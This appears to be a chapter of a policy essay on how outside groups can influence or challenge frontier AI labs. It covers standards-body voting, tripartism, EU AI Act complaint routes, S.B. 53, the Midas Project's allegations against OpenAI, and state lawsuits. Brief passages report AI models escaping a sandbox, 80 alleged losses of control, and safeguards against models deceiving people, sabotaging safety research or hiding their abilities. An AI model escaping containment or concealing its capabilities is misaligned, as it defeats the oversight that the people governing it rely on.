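Overdevest (2010), in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, argues that public comparisons with the FSC pushed the industry's rival labels to become stricter. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative later adopted outside audits and gave economic, environmental and social members equal shares of its board. The retailer Home Depot also helped by promising in 1999, after protests at its shops, to prefer certified wood. This gave suppliers a reason to care which label campaigners trusted.

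If the planned Standards Authority gave civil society a third of its votes, a frontier AI lab that lost an important vote could likewise leave and join a friendlier body, or write its own framework. Leaving would be harder under a statute such as the AI Act, so the Commission could have given civil society a formal share of the decision on the Code with less fear of losing the labs.

The drafters would also have to decide who belongs in which chamber. If industry-funded institutes could vote as civil society, a lab could gain votes in that chamber by funding several of them. The FSC puts members with a commercial interest, including the firms that carry out its audits, in the economic chamber. Under a similar rule, paid AI evaluators would be in the same chamber as the labs.

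A general veto would be risky for standards that must change quickly, because one chamber could block repairs to a test that models had learned to cheat. A veto only over changes that weaken the standard would avoid this. Tarnfield would need civil society's consent to raise its risk threshold nine days before a release, but the drafters could lower the threshold or fix a test without that consent.

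### Giving one group the regulator's powers

Votes on a text don't help much if officials later agree in private not to enforce it. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite proposed a remedy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which they called tripartism. It adds a public-interest group to the dealings between a regulator and a company, with three rights:

- The group sees all the information that the regulator has.
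- It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It can take the company to court under the same law as the regulator.

Under tripartism, a civil society group would learn of Tarnfield's new threshold on the same day as the AI Office. It would attend the meeting where Tarnfield explained the change. If officials accepted a poor explanation because they didn't want to delay a popular product, the group itself could ask a court to enforce the law.

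Workplace safety law in the Australian state of Victoria has some of these features. Workers elect a health and safety representative, who can inspect the workplace, formally order the employer to fix a hazard, and stop work if there is immediate danger. The employer can ask a government inspector to cancel the order. This works partly because the representative sees the hazard every day. Employees can observe an AI lab this closely but a campaign group can't, so a union or an elected staff representative might fill the role better.

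A company can capture the group as well as the regulator. If a lab has a 30% chance of winning over the regulator and an independent 30% chance of winning over the group, it has a 9% chance of winning over both, so tripartism helps considerably. But the two chances may not be independent, since the same few experts move between labs, government and non-profits. A lab could also gain influence over the group by funding it. A $500,000 grant would be a quarter of the income of a group with a $2 million budget, and about 0.1% of the $450 million that Tarnfield gained by skipping an evaluation.

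A group can also be too hostile. If it sues over every minor lapse, the lab's engineers will stop volunteering the information that the regulator needs for informal enforcement.

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer to both problems is to let groups compete for the role. If a group becomes too friendly or too zealous, a rival can persuade the regulator or the group's constituents to replace it. This is harder with frontier AI, because only a few groups have the technical knowledge and the incumbent would hold confidential material. A rival that suspected the incumbent of being too lenient with Tarnfield could not read the files needed to prove it. The regulator could make this less of a problem by appointing two groups with different funders, limiting their terms to three years, and publishing how each responded to every proposed settlement.

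## Letting outside groups challenge a standard or a lab

Once the drafters adopt a standard, an outside group loses whatever influence it had over the wording. It may still think the standard is too weak, or it may come to suspect that a lab is ignoring it. Five questions show how much a right to object at that stage is worth:

1. Who may use it?
2. What information can they get?
3. Does anyone owe them an answer?
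4. Who decides?
5. What remedy can follow?

A bad answer to one of the five questions can undermine good answers to the other four. For example, a right to challenge that anyone may use is of little use if nobody outside the lab can find out what the lab did, and a prompt, careful reply changes nothing if the official who writes it has no power over the lab.

Objecting to a standard is also different from objecting to a breach of it. When Tarnfield, the invented lab from the earlier examples, raised its risk threshold nine days before a release, critics could object that the new threshold was too high. That objection is mostly about acceptable risk, and a group can make it from published documents, but the group has to persuade whoever wrote the standard, which for a safety framework is the lab. When Tarnfield skipped its outside evaluation, critics could object to a breach, but they would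 have to prove what happened inside the company and persuade whoever enforces the rule.

### Complaints to the EU's AI Office

Article 89 of the AI Act gives downstream providers (companies that build their own products on someone else's model) the right to complain about that model. For example, a firm selling customer-service software built on Tarnfield's model could complain that Tarnfield had skipped a required test. The firm would already have some evidence, because the Act entitles it to technical information about the model.

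According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the firm must identify itself, give reasons and supply enough information for officials to assess the claim. The AI Office keeps complaints confidential and promises to tell the firm if its complaint is ineligible. It hasn't announced a deadline for deciding eligible complaints or promised to give reasons. A start-up that depends on Tarnfield's model might also not complain for fear that the details would identify it.

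Campaign groups can use a separate form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. It is open to any person or organisation, but it covers only certain AI systems and excludes Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. A campaign group could therefore complain about Tarnfield's chatbot but not about how Tarnfield tested the model inside it. The group could still write to the AI Office, but no procedure would require anyone to reply.

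A group might try to qualify as a downstream provider by offering a free chatbot built on Tarnfield's model, since the Act doesn't require the product to make money. The AI Office might well reject a complaint from such a group as artificial.

The same Act gives outsiders more power to challenge AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. A ban on these systems took effect on 2 December 2026, and The Brussels Times (2026) reports that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court.

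The table applies the five questions to the main EU routes.

| Route | Who may use it | Extra information | Answer owed | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 89 complaint | Companies building on the model | Technical documents from the lab | Only if ineligible | AI Office | Investigation of the lab |
| General complaint tool | Anyone, but not about duties on models | None | Only if ineligible | AI Office | Investigation of an AI system |
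| Article 90 alert | The scientific panel | Panel can ask the Commission to question a lab | Not to outsiders | AI Office | Evaluation of the model |
| Advisory Forum | Its members | Briefings from the AI Office | No | Commission | Advice |
| European Ombudsman | EU citizens and residents | Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files | Yes | Ombudsman | Non-binding recommendation |
| EU courts | Mostly those directly affected | Documents the court orders disclosed | Yes | Judges | Annulment of a decision |

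The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office may then evaluate the model. An outside group can send evidence to the panel's members, but they don't have to act on it or explain why they haven't.

The Advisory Forum brings companies, campaign groups and academics together to advise the Commission. Uuk reports that it elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial ones. The Commission has to consult the Forum before it requests a technical standard, so the non-commercial co-chair can raise objections early. But the Forum writes opinions only when the Commission or the member states'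 AI Board asks for them, and it has no role in deciding whether a lab has broken the rules.

The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions and must tell the complainant the outcome. A group can complain to it about how the AI Office ran the drafting of the Code, such as its use of consultants with industry ties, but not about a lab.

### Why a voluntary code is hard to attack in court

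Under the treaties, EU courts can annul acts of the EU institutions that have binding legal effects, but not recommendations or opinions. The Code of Practice is voluntary and the Commission endorsed it in an opinion, so there is little for a court to annul.

Another obstacle is standing, the right to bring a case. In 1963 the Court of Justice turned away a German fruit importer, Plaumann, because a Commission decision addressed to Germany did not affect it differently from any other importer. In 1998 the Court used the same test to reject a case by Greenpeace and local residents over EU funding for power stations in the Canary Islands. Under this test, there may be no one with standing to challenge a decision that puts everyone at equal risk. Later treaty changes relaxed the test for some general rules, but a challenger must still show a direct effect on its own legal position.

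Challengers can sometimes avoid both obstacles by going through a national court. The French banking federation challenged a national regulator's decision to apply non-binding guidelines from the European Banking Authority. The French court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice to review the guidelines, which it did in 2021. This route would rarely work for frontier models, because the AI Office enforces the rules itself and there will seldom be a national decision to challenge.

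If the Commission fines Tarnfield, the lab can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, and can argue that officials read too much into the Code. A campaign group that thinks the fine is too small has no equivalent appeal. FINRA's appeals have the same imbalance.

### What the courts have settled about harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are easier to bring before a judge than the Code. In the leading case, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the floors of a Dublin youth centre had cracked because the stone beneath them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder paid for the repairs, then sued the stone's supplier. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the latter could interpret the European standard for the stone.

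The Court ruled that it can interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. A private body had written the standard in this case, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the process and published the reference that gave it legal effect. The ruling left open whether an outside group can have a harmonised standard struck down for being too weak.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned two non-profits' request to the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, which standards bodies normally sell. The Commission refused, citing copyright. The Court ruled that the public interest in disclosure came first, since people may need to read a standard to check whether a product meets it. It did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

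Once the EU has a harmonised standard for frontier models, the two rulings would let an outside group get the text without paying for it, and would let a national judge hearing a dispute over a contract or an injury ask the Court of Justice what the standard requires. But only member states and the European Parliament can use the formal procedure for objecting that a standard falls short of the law, so a campaign group would have to persuade one of them to object.

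Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that industry's role in writing standards and codes could loosen the limits on AI agents. If they are right, outsiders most need to be able to challenge the content of those standards and codes, where their rights are weakest.

### What outsiders can do under the American state laws

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois gives outside groups a right to sue a lab that breaks them, so enforcement falls to public officials. In California, the attorney general enforces the law.

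Employees have better rights under S.B. 53 than anyone else outside government. A large developer must let staff who work on catastrophic risk report concerns anonymously within the company, and must update them every month on what it has done. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue it. So an employee who reports that Tarnfield skipped a test must be told how the company responded, while a campaign group with the same suspicion has no right to an answer. These protections don't cover contractors or staff in most other jobs, who have to rely on California's general labour law.

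The other gap is outside groups' lack of information. S.B. 53 exempts labs' reports of safety incidents from public records requests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that no law in force required labs to disclose such incidents to the public.

An outside group also cannot demand that a lab's framework be stricter, because S.B. 53 lets the lab decide what the framework contains. New York may become a partial exception, because its new office will generally have to invite comments on regulations it proposes, and opponents with standing can then challenge the final regulations in court.

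### The Midas Project's case against OpenAI

The Midas Project tested these limits less than six weeks after S.B. 53 took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for models with High cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its duty under S.B. 53 to follow its own framework. OpenAI disputes that it violated the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

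OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on proxy tests and the judgment of its internal safety advisers, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

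The Midas Project countered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI instead explained its reading in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another campaign group, thought the original wording was clear.

OpenAI's defence may be sincere, but it exposes a weakness in S.B. 53, which lets a lab benefit from its own vague drafting. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but the law has no such rule for safety frameworks.

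The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project could not make the office investigate, set a deadline or explain a decision to do nothing. The group also could not obtain the proxy tests or ask a judge what the framework meant. OpenAI responded to a journalist, but a group that failed to interest the press might have got no response.

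In September the group raised a complaint that was easier to check. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promised to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

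OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but outsiders can't find out. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

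Campaigning against a lab can also burden a small group. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on the Midas Project and Encode in its legal dispute with Elon Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI demanded all of the Midas Project's communications with journalists, among others. OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. That is a legitimate question in a lawsuit, but a group with a handful of staff still has to find a lawyer and search its files.

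### Suing the labs under older laws

In November 2026, both the state and a group of non-profits used California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers almost any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice.

On 12 November Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their current best models. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint relies partly on California's public policy of promoting safe frontier AI. The non-profits are trying to use the state's AI policy in court even though S.B. 53 gives them no right to sue.

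The non-profits' standing to sue may depend on how their staff spent their time. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have needed to show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an association of doctors could meet this test because its staff had spent time countering an insurer's policy, as long as they hadn't done so merely to prepare a lawsuit. The non-profits evidently have this ruling in mind, since they claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

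The remedy is harder to win. A judge might order a lab to run a missing test, but would probably hesitate to halt an industry's work over harms that mostly haven't happened yet.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI four days later, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and make it surrender profits from any misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them, which would matter far less than the court-ordered changes.

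OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims in either case.

The state's case also shows that an official can demand much more than an outside group can. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which the Midas Project could not have done. Even so, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office complained OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered. Outsiders can send information to a public tip line, but the attorney general does not have to reply.

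Other states have also brought cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that this request was still pending in mid-November. If one state's attorney general doesn't respond to a group, the group can therefore approach another state's, but the attorney general still decides whether to sue.

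### How garment unions could take brands to arbitration

Garment workers' unions obtained a much stronger right after Rana Plaza, a building full of clothing factories near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories but had not examined the building's structure. Within weeks, two global union federations and dozens of clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that more than 200 brands eventually joined. It worked like this:

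1. Independent engineers inspected the factories that supplied the brands and published what they found.
2. Each brand had to make its suppliers fix the hazards by set deadlines, help to make the repairs affordable, and stop buying from a factory that refused.
3. A union that thought a brand had broken these promises could take the dispute to a committee with equal numbers of union and brand representatives and a chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide.
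4. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

The Bangladesh Accord does well on all five questions. The unions had a right to use the procedure, the published inspections gave them evidence, and the committee had to give them a decision. Independent arbitrators made the final ruling and could order a brand to pay.

In 2016 the union federations brought two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that two brands had not made their suppliers carry out repairs on time or helped them afford the work. The brands argued that the claims were inadmissible, but in September 2017 the arbitrators allowed the cases to proceed. Both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers.

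The procedure took more than a year to reach settlements, and the brands' names stayed secret, but it led to $2 million for repairs.

The Bangladesh Accord covered over 1,600 factories. By May 2018, they had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many had missed their deadlines. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies had set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable right to arbitrate. It reported 93% of repairs complete when it closed at the end of 2018, which casts some doubt on how much arbitration contributed to the Accord's results.

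The two figures aren't directly comparable because the Alliance covered fewer factories, some of which also belonged to the Accord, and ran several months longer. Both programmes inspected factories and threatened them with the loss of major customers, which may explain most of the progress. Arbitration probably mattered most when a brand rather than a factory failed to do its part.

A frontier AI version could let a union or a campaign group sign the same contract as the labs. If Tarnfield skipped its outside evaluation, the group could ask an arbitrator to order Tarnfield to run it. The group would need something like the published inspection reports, perhaps a regular notice from the verifier listing the required tests Tarnfield had completed. Labs would also have to agree to this. The clothing brands signed under heavy public pressure after more than a thousand deaths. The White House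 Accord has no signatory from outside government and industry.

### Keeping objections from causing delay

Labs can reasonably fear that broad rights to object would cause delays. A rival might file a complaint just before a release, or a downstream provider might threaten to file one to get a better price. A regulator could also spend its time answering form letters instead of examining more dangerous problems.

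Some of this is manageable. Suppose twelve labs each release six models a year, every release attracts two serious complaints, and one official needs five days to handle each complaint. That makes 144 complaints and 720 working days a year, enough work for about three full-time staff. The regulator can also let a release go ahead while it considers a complaint, and suspend the model only if it finds evidence of serious danger.

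Legislators can also limit who may complain. EU environmental law lets a non-profit ask an EU institution to review certain decisions if the group has existed for more than two years and works mainly on the environment. The institution must reply, normally within 16 weeks and never later than 22, and the group can then go to court. A similar rule for AI would keep out rivals and groups set up for a single complaint, but it would also exclude genuine new groups for their first two years.

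Private lawsuits need different limits. Under the US Clean Water Act, a citizen must give 60 days' notice before suing a polluter, and generally can't sue if the government is already pursuing the same violation in court. The notice gives the company time to fix the problem and officials a chance to take over the case. A group could usually build its case from discharge reports that the polluter had to file, so weak claims were fairly easy to spot.

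Britain limits the number of complainants in another way. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, ministers designate consumer bodies that can make a "super-complaint" about a market feature that seems to be significantly harming consumers. The competition regulator then has 90 days to publish a reasoned response. In September 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies were charging loyal customers more than new ones. The regulator replied that December, estimating the extra cost at about £4 billion a year across five markets. In 2022 the financial regulator banned the practice in home and motor insurance.

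A super-complaint doesn't guarantee a remedy. Unlike tripartism, it also doesn't give the complainant access to the regulator's information or a right to sue. Officials decide which critics are respectable enough to use it, and they may prefer large, polite organisations. The rules could require officials to designate at least one group that has technical expertise and no industry funding, and smaller groups could bring their evidence to that group.

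If even this modest procedure, with its 90-day rule, had applied in California and a designated group had taken up the Midas Project's complaint on 10 February, the attorney general would have had to publish an answer by 11 May. OpenAI would then have known, before it released GPT-5.6 in preview that June, how the state interpreted the company's duty to follow its own framework.
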